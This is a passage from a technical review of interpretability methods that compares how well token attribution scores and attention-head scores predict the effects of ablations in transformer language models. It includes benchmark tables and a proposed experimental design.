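To find circuits, Edin and colleagues used GIM's gradients in edge attribution patching (EAP), which takes about as much compute as standard EAP. They tested it on MIB, the circuit benchmark described earlier, where a higher CPR and a lower CMD are better.

| Task and model | CPR: GIM | CPR: EAP-IG | CPR: EAP | CMD: GIM | CMD: EAP-IG | CMD: EAP |
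|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 2.24 | 1.85 | 1.20 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 2.02 | 1.63 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 3.54 | 3.20 | 1.29 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1 | 2.54 | 2.08 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 2.47 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
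| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 2.52 | 1.64 | 1.49 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | 1.65 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| ARC (easy), Gemma-2 | 2.36 | 1.53 | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| ARC (easy), Llama-3.1 | 1.39 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| ARC (challenge), Llama-3.1 | 1.65 | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Average | 2.13 | 1.56 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

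GIM had the highest CPR in every row but the first, where exact edge patching reached 2.30. On CMD it only tied with EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because MIB selects edges for it by absolute score, so a method that correctly identifies harmful edges includes them in the circuit and loses faithfulness. Their complaint is reasonable, but CPR doesn't penalize circuits for overshooting the model. The results are good evidence that GIM separates helpful edges from harmful ones, but not that its circuits match the model better than those from EAP-IG.

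Edin and colleagues tested token attribution with seven models and six datasets: yes/no questions (BoolQ), fact checking (FEVER and SciFact), film reviews, Twitter sentiment and hate speech. They replaced tokens with a whitespace token and measured comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better). The table shows the published scores averaged over the six datasets, with comprehensiveness first. There was no version of AttnLRP for Gemma.

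| Model | GIM | AttnLRP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.56 / 0.13 | – | 0.55 / 0.20 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.42 / 0.11 | – | 0.32 / 0.22 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.68 / 0.26 | 0.65 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.52 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.73 / 0.36 | 0.73 / 0.39 | 0.59 / 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.67 / 0.50 | 0.65 / 0.50 | 0.47 / 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.70 / 0.29 | 0.72 / 0.27 | 0.07 / 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.69 / 0.40 | 0.68 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

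GIM had the best comprehensiveness in 24 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset and tied for first in 5. It had the best sufficiency in 33 and tied for first in 3. Its lead over AttnLRP is small, and the comparison left out deletion methods such as ContextCite because they took too much compute. The comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests both remove many tokens together, which suits GIM because it was designed to estimate joint effects.

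The same modified backward pass thus improved scores for edges between components, by CPR, and for tokens. To find out which change was responsible, Edin and colleagues removed each one in turn, but only for tokens. These are averages over the six datasets and five of the models:

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
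| Without the fixed normalisation divisor | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of GIM's three changes, the correction for attention self-repair contributes the least. Most of the gain comes from the other two, which both predate GIM. Adding any one change to ordinary gradients helped less consistently than combining all three.

Estimating a joint effect isn't always the right aim. An editor who plans to delete one of the two statements about Rome needs the 0.33, and a larger score would mislead them. Edin and colleagues likewise note that GIM assumes a change affects all the interacting attention scores, which isn't true of every change.

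### Dividing credit among copies

Suppose a prompt states a fact $m$ times, and any one statement is enough for the full effect of 1. Another approach is to remove many different sets of tokens and share the credit among the $m$ statements.

| Copies | Leave-one-out | Surrogate, half the text dropped | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
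| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 |

If a text states a fact $m$ times, a copy makes a difference only when all the others are missing. If each is missing with probability 1/2, this happens with probability $1/2^{m-1}$, which is the weight the surrogate gives each copy. The Shapley value gives each copy a share of $1/m$, the probability that it comes first in a random order. Only the Shapley values always add up to the full effect. A surrogate such as ContextCite can therefore miss a fact that the text repeats often, especially because LASSO sets small weights to zero.

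Exact Shapley values for a 1,000-token prompt would require $2^{1000}$ versions of the text. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the language model with a much simpler predictor. For each token in the text, the method stores a vector representing the words before it. To explain a word in the response, it looks up the stored vectors most similar to the text leading up to that word. The predictor chooses whichever token followed the closest match, and scores 1 point if this is the word the language model wrote. When the prediction uses only the closest match, the time needed to calculate exact Shapley values grows only in proportion to the length of the text. If the two best matches are the two statements about Rome, each gets 0.5.

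On two sets of questions where people had marked the passage behind each key word, TokenShapley found the right passage 91 to 93% and 82 to 85% of the time with three models. A method based on similar internal vectors found it 76 to 84% and 62 to 71% of the time. The results were closer when Xiao and colleagues deleted the chosen sentences from news articles and measured the fall in the log-probability of the summary. The fall was 1.01 and 1.33 for TokenShapley on two models, and 1.38 and 1.48 for ContextCite with 64 ablations. Deleting sentences is the better test of influence on the model. TokenShapley's values are exact for the stand-in, which may not respond to deletions as the language model does.

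Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, want repeated text to get less credit. They score a passage $C_i$ by the information it gives about the output $\hat{T}$ once the rest of the text, $C_{\setminus i}$, is known:

$$\Delta_i = I(C_i;\, \hat{T} \mid C_{\setminus i})$$

Sengupta and colleagues then divide each score by the total, which prevents someone from making an instruction look more important by repeating it. But they prove that two exact duplicates both get zero. That conflicts with their illustration, in which two people give the same directions and the first should get most of the credit. The score helps an engineer find text that is safe to cut one passage at a time, but it can't identify what an answer depends on when that information appears twice.

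### Interactions and group removal

Instead of dividing the credit, we can measure the redundancy itself. Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, do this for pairs of tokens. If $\phi(S)$ is the model's output after ablating the tokens in $S$, the interaction between tokens $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{\lVert \phi(\varnothing) - \phi(A) - \phi(B) + \phi(A,B) \rVert}{\lVert \phi(\varnothing) \rVert}$$

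For the two statements about Rome, this score is |3.60 − 3.27 − 3.27 + 0| / 3.60 = 0.82. The high score correctly indicates that separate deletions are misleading. But the formula discards the sign, so the score can be high whether two tokens can replace each other or only work together. For example, if deleting either of two words removed the whole 3.60, the score would be 1.

Singhvi and colleagues found that tokens in GPT-2 and BERT interact less when they are further apart or further from the predicted word. Words in a fixed expression such as "break a leg" often interacted more than other pairs at the same distance. An input of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs to test. As with heads, pairwise scores can also miss a fact that appears three times.

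Removing a group takes far fewer runs if we already know which tokens belong together. Yuan and colleagues searched for copies automatically and masked all of them, which closed 78% of the gap between masking only the listed location and masking every annotated location. A simpler rule that masked every occurrence of the key text had at least as much effect, but it covered three times the area, so some of its effect may come from removing other information.

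Whole sentences or paragraphs are convenient groups, and they are the units in Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*. AttriBoT approximates their leave-one-out scores, measured by the log-probability of the response, and combines several ways to save compute:

- Reusing the stored keys and values of the text before the deleted source halves the work in theory and made scoring about 1.6 times faster in practice.
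- Scoring whole paragraphs first makes it possible to score sentences only in the paragraphs with the highest scores.
- A smaller model from the same family can do some or all of the scoring. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one.

Together, these steps made scoring more than 300 times faster. On three question-answering datasets, AttriBoT was better than other methods with similar running times at recovering the sources with unusually high leave-one-out scores.

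AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out and is judged against it, so even a perfect AttriBoT would give both statements about Rome a low score. Its first step, which scores whole paragraphs, relies on a paragraph's score being close to the sum of its sentence scores. On one dataset the correlation between the two was 0.97. But if both statements were in one paragraph, the paragraph's score would be 3.60 and the sum only 0.65. The first step would then keep the paragraph, but the second would still miss the sentences. If the statements were in separate paragraphs, both paragraphs could score too low to be kept. If only one were kept, its statement would get the full score, because the other copy would be gone.

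### Text that the model can reconstruct

A token can be redundant even if nothing in the prompt repeats it. In the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, deleting the 6 loses no information because the other numbers imply it. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) studied how models cope with such gaps. They trained two small transformers, with 4 and 10 layers and no feed-forward networks, on undamaged number sequences. They also tested five existing models (Gemma-3-1B, OLMo-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-4-31B) on questions with deleted, replaced or misspelled words, or with irrelevant sentences added.

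The 10-layer model was trained only on undamaged sequences, but it still predicted the next number correctly 95% of the time when zeros replaced 10% of the sequence, and 67% of the time when they replaced 30%. A leave-one-out score would therefore be low for most of the numbers, even though the model needs some of them to do the task.

Garg and Beck used activation patching to find where the damage mattered. In the first layer of the 10-layer model, restoring the original values had about 20 times more effect at a damaged position than at an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring them had more effect at the undamaged positions, and in late layers nearly all of the effect was at the final position. The larger models showed a similar shift, though the layers where it happened varied by task.

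Changing where heads attend didn't show where the recovery happens either. In the 10-layer model, Garg and Beck made some or all of the eight heads in one layer attend equally to every available position. With 30% of the sequence damaged, changing all eight heads gave an accuracy of 65%, averaged over the choice of layer, compared with 67% for the unchanged model. Since this model has only attention layers, its heads must produce the recovery, but no single layer's attention pattern seems essential. They didn't repeat this test on the five larger models.

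The experiments also suggest that gradients are least reliable for the deletions that matter most. Garg and Beck compared the actual change in a logit with a linear estimate as they moved the final position's vector from its undamaged to its damaged value. The estimate was accurate for small steps, but for the full step its error was several times larger on inputs where the model went on to fail than on those where it recovered.

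The effect of a deletion also depends on training. After further training on sequences with half of the numbers replaced, the 10-layer model's accuracy fell to 50% only at 90% damage, compared with 40% damage before the retraining. Its accuracy on undamaged sequences barely changed. Deletion scores for the same numbers would be lower in the retrained model, even if it used those numbers just as much when they were present.

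## Which level better predicts the effect of an intervention

Redundancy can make an important head or token look unimportant, so the real test of a score is whether it predicts what happens when someone removes or changes something. With $D(S)$ again the drop in the output after ablating a set $S$ of units, and $s_i$ the score of unit $i$, the usual prediction adds up the scores:

$$\hat{D}(S) = \sum_{i \in S} s_i$$

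Good scores keep $\hat{D}(S)$ close to $D(S)$ even for sets that played no part in computing them.

Nearly all published tests stay within one level. Researchers check token scores by deleting tokens and head scores by ablating heads, so they measure the accuracy of each on a different task. Predicting across levels, such as using head scores to predict the effect of deleting a sentence, is harder and much less studied. The answer also depends on whether we want to predict one output or an average over a dataset.

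### Why published accuracies are hard to compare

A score's measured accuracy depends on how much the test removes. Suppose units A and B can each supply the whole answer, so the output falls by 1 only when both are missing. The test removes each unit independently with probability $q$, and we give the units the scores that best fit those removals. A linear surrogate with these scores explains the following share of the variance in the output:

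$$R^2 = \frac{2q}{1+q}$$

| Chance of removing each unit | 5% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Every column uses the same model and scoring method. ContextCite drops each sentence with probability 1/2, while tests on model components often remove 10% or less of the components. In this example, sentences would therefore look much more predictable than components even if both were equally redundant.

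The damage done by removing a random set also depends on the share removed. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* reports that ablating the 12 highest-ranked heads badly damaged a model's ability to judge directions in images, while ablating 12 random heads had little effect. But ablating about 200 random heads, or 24% of the total, also destroyed the ability. If a study compared removing a few heads with removing a quarter of the tokens, any difference in damage could therefore come from the share removed rather than from the choice between heads and tokens.

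Different measures of success also make the two levels hard to compare. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applied one method to both inputs and attention heads. The method masks random sets of units, trains decision trees to predict the output, and extracts the effects of single units and of combinations from the trees. The paper measured $R^2$ on 1,000 new masks per example for words, sentences and image patches, but for the heads of Llama-3.1-8B it measured accuracy on exam questions after pruning. Pruning only requires finding heads that the model can do without, whereas a high $R^2$ requires predicting the effects of harmful removals as well.

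Accounting for interactions helped in both tests. On inputs, LASSO scores for single units stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while predictions that included combinations kept improving and explained about 15 to 25% more. On heads, including combinations let Butler and colleagues prune more heads. Adding up separate scores therefore has a limit at both levels, but these results don't show which limit is lower.

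### COAR and the sum of component scores

In 2024, Shah and colleagues tested how well summed component scores predict a model's outputs after ablation. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), fits a linear function to the model's outputs on one example under tens of thousands of random ablations. They then ablated new random sets of components and measured the correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

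| Model and task | Units set to zero | Share removed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, classifying images | 22,720 convolution filters | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 1% | 0.89 |
| | | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| | | 5% | 0.83 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions | 55,552 blocks of ten weight vectors | 1% | 0.66 |
| | | 2.5% | 0.66 |
| | | 5% | 0.58 |

On the image classifier, the best alternative was leave-one-out, with a correlation of only 0.34. Squaring the correlations shows that COAR explained 42% of the variance and leave-one-out 12%. COAR's extra runs don't explain the gap, because it still did better with 20,000 runs instead of 100,000, which is fewer than leave-one-out needs for 22,720 filters. Measuring each component alone is evidently a poor way to predict the effect of ablating several together, as Michel and colleagues' pruning results also suggested.

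In both language-model tests, Shah and colleagues scored individual weight vectors from attention and feed-forward layers rather than whole attention heads, each of which contains many such vectors. Zeroing one vector is a much smaller change than zeroing a head, and the output may respond more linearly to small changes. They also averaged the GPT-2 output over all the tokens in a story, which may make it smoother. The Phi-2 test is closer to attributing one decision, and its correlations are lower. Shah and colleagues report no leave-one-out comparison for either language model.

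The best scores also depended on the size of the planned ablation. On ResNet-50, scores fitted with 5% of the filters removed better predicted small ablations, and scores fitted with 10% removed better predicted large ones. An engineer who plans to prune a tenth of a model should therefore fit the scores to removals of about that size.

### One method for tokens and components

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* scores both levels with one method, LTP. LTP starts with the output vector $u_w$ of the answer word and carries it backwards through the layers to get a direction $t$ at every point in the residual stream. A unit that writes the vector $x$ at a given point gets the score $x \cdot t$. LTP scores tokens at the bottom of the stream, and heads and feed-forward neurons where they write to it.

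Both tests set units to zero in order of their scores. Disruption is the probability of the right answer after removing the highest-scoring units, so lower is better. Recovery is that probability after removing all the other units, so higher is better. The table shows the area under the recovery curve minus the area under the disruption curve for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Units | Task | LTP | Best other method | Random |
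|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Completing facts | 28.1 | 19.6 | 8.6 |
| Tokens | Questions about a passage | 74.8 | 72.4 | 1.8 |
| Tokens | Film reviews | 30.2 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Heads and neurons | Completing facts | 123.5 | 92.8 | 7.8 |
| Heads and neurons | IOI | 86.9 | 92.9 | 5.7 |

LTP beat the alternatives in four of the five rows. Among the alternatives, the best token method was always a form of attention weight, and the best component method ranked heads by the size of their activations. No method in the token comparison deleted tokens to compute its scores, so the results don't show whether LTP can match leave-one-out or ContextCite.

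LTP's lead also varied between models. Average attention did better than LTP on film reviews with Llama-2-7B (31.9 against 26.3), and DePass did better than LTP at completing facts with Qwen3-4B (20.5 against 15.8). When ranking components on the IOI task in Qwen3-4B, LTP scored 54.9 and ranking by activation size scored 82.5. In GPT-2 Large, attribution patching recovered more of the answer's probability than LTP on both component tasks.

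The two rows on completing facts don't show that component scores are four times as good as token scores. Keeping only half the tokens of a short sentence usually ruins it, whereas keeping only half the components can make the answer more likely than it was in the intact model, as with the circuits that overshot the model on MIB. A score can therefore exceed 100.

The component rows also give little evidence about heads in particular, because they rank Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads together with roughly 450,000 feed-forward neurons. A comparison of LTP scores with exact activation patching on 200 IOI prompts gives better evidence. Across the 1,024 heads, the scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the patching effects, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39, but about 900 of them had almost no effect, so their order was mostly noise.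 Among the heads with a real effect, the rank correlation was 0.905.

The two levels also need different settings. LTP has to divide credit between content, meaning what a unit passes on (through values, for example), and what controls the passing (such as queries and keys). On the fact-completion task, token scores were most accurate when 50 to 70% of the credit went to content, and component scores when about 20% did. The default of 50% is a compromise. In a separate test on the IOI task, it lowered component scores to 87.7, compared with 113.5 when 30% of the credit went to content.

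One backward pass can produce useful scores for both tokens and components, as Edin and colleagues also found with GIM, but the most accurate version differs between the two.

### Heads and tokens behind the same effect

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) comes closest to comparing the two levels on one output measure. It examines how models respond to the balance of evidence in a prompt. The researchers gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, each either B or C, followed by 50 copies of A. Each prompt ended with a request to choose the word "various" or "successful". Neither answer is right, but the logit difference between them changes when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150. The researchers call this change the count effect and tried to find the heads that carry it.

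The researchers ranked all 384 heads by how much each one's direct contribution to the logit difference changed between the two counts. They then tested the most promising heads by intervention and built a set of up to 12, adding at each step the head that most improved the set as a whole. A good set had to remove the count effect when they zeroed its outputs at the final position, and reproduce the effect when they replaced those outputs with averages from prompts with the other count.

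They also searched for 50 of the 200 symbol positions to replace with A, again choosing one at a time, based only on how much the replacement reduced the count effect. The table shows how much of the effect each intervention removed.

| Order of symbols | Heads chosen | Chosen heads | Random heads | 50 chosen positions | 50 random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 2.0% | 85.2% | 24.5% |
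| All Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 4.3% | 91.5% | 25.8% |
| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 6.1% | 84.0% | 24.9% |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 6.9% | 79.5% | 25.2% |

Neither level does consistently better, and the comparison isn't fair. The head sets contain at most 3% of the heads, while the masks cover 25% of the symbols. The search for heads also had to satisfy two goals, and the search for positions only one. Most importantly, both searches were designed to find sets with large measured effects, so the results don't show how well separate scores would predict the effect of an arbitrary set.

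The token results are also hard to interpret because the effect of masking depends heavily on which positions are masked. Masking 50 random positions removes about a quarter of the count effect, as we would expect if every symbol mattered equally. In the three fixed orders, the two prompts in each pair differ at exactly 100 positions, so masking 50 leaves at least half of those differences in place, yet the effect falls by 84% or more. Either some positions matter far more than others, or adding As in the right places changes how the model responds to the remaining symbols.

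Li and colleagues tested prediction for heads by sampling 500 sets of heads for each order and comparing the sum of the heads' direct contributions to the count effect with the result of ablating the whole set. The correlations ranged from 0.84 to 0.92. Simple sums can work well for heads, at least in this setting, where the prompts are highly regular and the interventions affect only the final position. Even with a high correlation, every prediction could be wrong by the same factor. There was no matching test for tokens.

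### From an average to one decision

Engineers often rank attention heads over a dataset and then use the ranking to explain a single output. *Characterize Then Distill* tests whether this works for Qwen3-14B, which read hospital discharge summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651. Each code begins with a letter for a broad area of medicine, so the model chooses the area with a single token. The output measure is how strongly the model prefers the letter it wrote over all the others.

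The study ranked the model's 1,600 heads by their average effect over 100 summaries. It then removed the top heads on each summary, or copied their outputs into another patient's summary where the model had chosen a different letter. These are the medians over the summaries:

| Heads | Preference removed | Preference restored in another summary |
|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Top 8 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
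| Top 40 | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| Random 40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A value above 1 in the middle column means the model no longer preferred the original letter. The top eight heads did more damage than random heads on 95 of the 100 summaries, and restored more of the choice on all 100. A ranking based on averages can therefore predict which heads matter in a single decision, at least when all the decisions are of the same kind. Rankings made separately for each summary sometimes worked better, but with 40 heads the shared ranking came within 0.04 of them at restoring the choice. Each summary also had too few decisions to rank the heads reliably.

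Averages can also pick out heads that matter everywhere. The study repeated its measurements at positions in ordinary prose where the model wasn't choosing a code, treating a random letter as the answer. Even there, 309 heads had a significantly positive effect and 282 a significantly negative one. The study subtracted these background effects before ranking the heads. Without such a correction, an average score may correctly predict that removing a head will change the output but give little information about the head's role in the decision being studied.

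### Predicting one level from the other

Head scores alone aren't enough to predict the effect of deleting a token. We also need to know where each head reads and what it copies from there. In the "Rome is in" model, heads A and B contributed 3.0 and 0.8 to the logit. With these same scores, deleting "Rome" would have removed the whole 3.8 if both heads had read only from that word, but about 3.0 if B had instead read only from "is", leaving aside the change in attention weights.

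Some methods add part of this information. Chowdhury and colleagues did so in their token scores, but they didn't test those scores by deleting tokens. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) finds the circuit that a model uses to answer from a supplied text, then uses the attention of one head in that circuit to locate the tokens that each answer came from. It reports strong results, but the answers in this task are literal spans of the text, so a head that copies the answer has to attend to it. When an answer combines several passages, a single head is less likely to attend to all of them.

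AT2, from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, is the best evidence that information about heads can predict the effect of deleting tokens, though it uses where heads attend rather than how much each head matters.

Even the attention pattern isn't enough to predict the effect of deleting tokens without fitting to measured deletions, as AT2 does. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that several language models, including a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, attended to much the same tokens, but that the effects of ablating those tokens differed between models. Any fixed formula based on attention alone would give similar token scores for all of the models, so it would be wrong for some.

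Editing the text can also test an explanation based on attention heads. The layer-30 head in *Characterize Then Distill* reads earlier mentions of a competing code, so removing those mentions should weaken the choice between the two codes, and it did. But the study found no difference between replacing the competing code with filler and replacing it with another code. The edit may have worked simply by disrupting the text, so the result is only weak evidence for the explanation.

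There is even less evidence that token scores can predict the effect of removing heads. The closest case is the retrieval test by Gema and colleagues, where knowing which sentence held the answer helped to find the important heads. But that test didn't use token scores to predict how much removing each head would harm performance.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare head scores and token scores fairly on one output measure. Existing models and methods are enough to run one:

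1. **Same inputs.** Use pairs of prompts with equal numbers of tokens, the same final token and different right answers. Some should state the key fact once and others twice. For GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, prompts of about 144 tokens would give both levels a similar number of units.
2. **Same measure.** Use the logit difference between the two answers throughout.
3. **Same kind of replacement.** Replace a token with the token at the same position in the other prompt, and a head's output with its output on the other prompt at every position.
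4. **Same scoring method and effort.** Compute leave-one-out scores and fit a linear surrogate at each level, with the same number of model runs per unit.
5. **Held-out joint ablations.** Replace new random sets containing 5, 10, 25 and 50% of the units, and measure $R^2$ separately for each prompt and share.

The paired prompts put both levels on the same scale, because the token scores and the head scores have to divide up the same total change in logit difference. Replacing all the tokens in one prompt with those of the other produces the other prompt's logit difference. Replacing the outputs of all the heads does too, because the final token is the same in both prompts and only heads bring information from other positions to the final one.

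Every set of units removed in a test should be the same size. If the sizes vary, removing a larger set usually does more damage, so even a method that gives every unit the same score will seem to predict the damage. Removing equal shares of heads and tokens may still do unequal damage, so researchers should also compare the two levels at removals that cause the same average drop.

The same data could test prediction across levels. A method such as position-aware edge attribution patching scores the connection between each head and each source token. Summing the scores by token would predict the effects of the token replacements, and summing them by head would predict the effects of the head replacements. The prompts that state a fact twice would show how much of any difference between the levels comes from redundancy in the text.

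### Editing a prompt, editing a model and facing a new input

Token scores are the better choice for editing a prompt because they measure the same kind of change. Scores from deleting words or sentences, whichever is closer in size to the planned edit, are the safest. For a single edit, running the model on the edited prompt takes less compute than calculating scores and shows the edit's exact effect. Scores become useful when there are many possible edits, but the editor should still test repeated statements of a fact as a group.

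Someone who wants to prune or edit a model needs scores for its components, since token scores don't identify any part of the model to change. The scores should come from joint ablations where possible. Shah and colleagues used COAR this way on image classifiers, looking for components whose scores differed most between the examples they wanted to change and a set of reference examples. Zeroing eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy. In another classifier, zeroing 25 components removed most of the effect of a hidden trigger planted in the training data, raising accuracy on images with the trigger from 37% to 84%. Shah and colleagues didn't try such edits on language models, where backup heads may be a bigger obstacle. Conditional co-ablation can help find those backups before an engineer relies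 on an edit.

Head rankings have an advantage on new inputs, because the same heads are present for every text, while token scores have to be computed again for each one. How far a head ranking carries over depends on what has changed. When *Characterize Then Distill* gave the model a shortlist of codes instead of the full list, 31 or 32 of the top 40 heads for each kind of choice stayed the same, but the top eight heads for choosing a code's first letter restored 0.47 of the choice, down from 0.67.

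Li and colleagues tried a larger change, from symbols to ordinary language. The model read 16 reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and answered whether more of them supported one state than the other. It was right 77.2% of the time. They then zeroed eight heads:

| Heads chosen on | Count effect removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-language reports | 73.4% | 15.2 points |
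| Symbol prompts with yes/no answers | 42.8% | 8.2 points |
| Random choice from the same layers | 5.9% | 0.8 points |

Heads found with meaningless symbols affected accuracy about half as much as heads chosen for the new task, which is a lot given how different the prompts are. But both tasks have "yes" or "no" answers, so the shared heads may help produce the answer rather than evaluate the evidence.

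Changing the answer words on the symbol prompts supports the same conclusion. The heads chosen for the answer words "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Choosing heads again for "cat" and "dog" raised the 38% to 64%.
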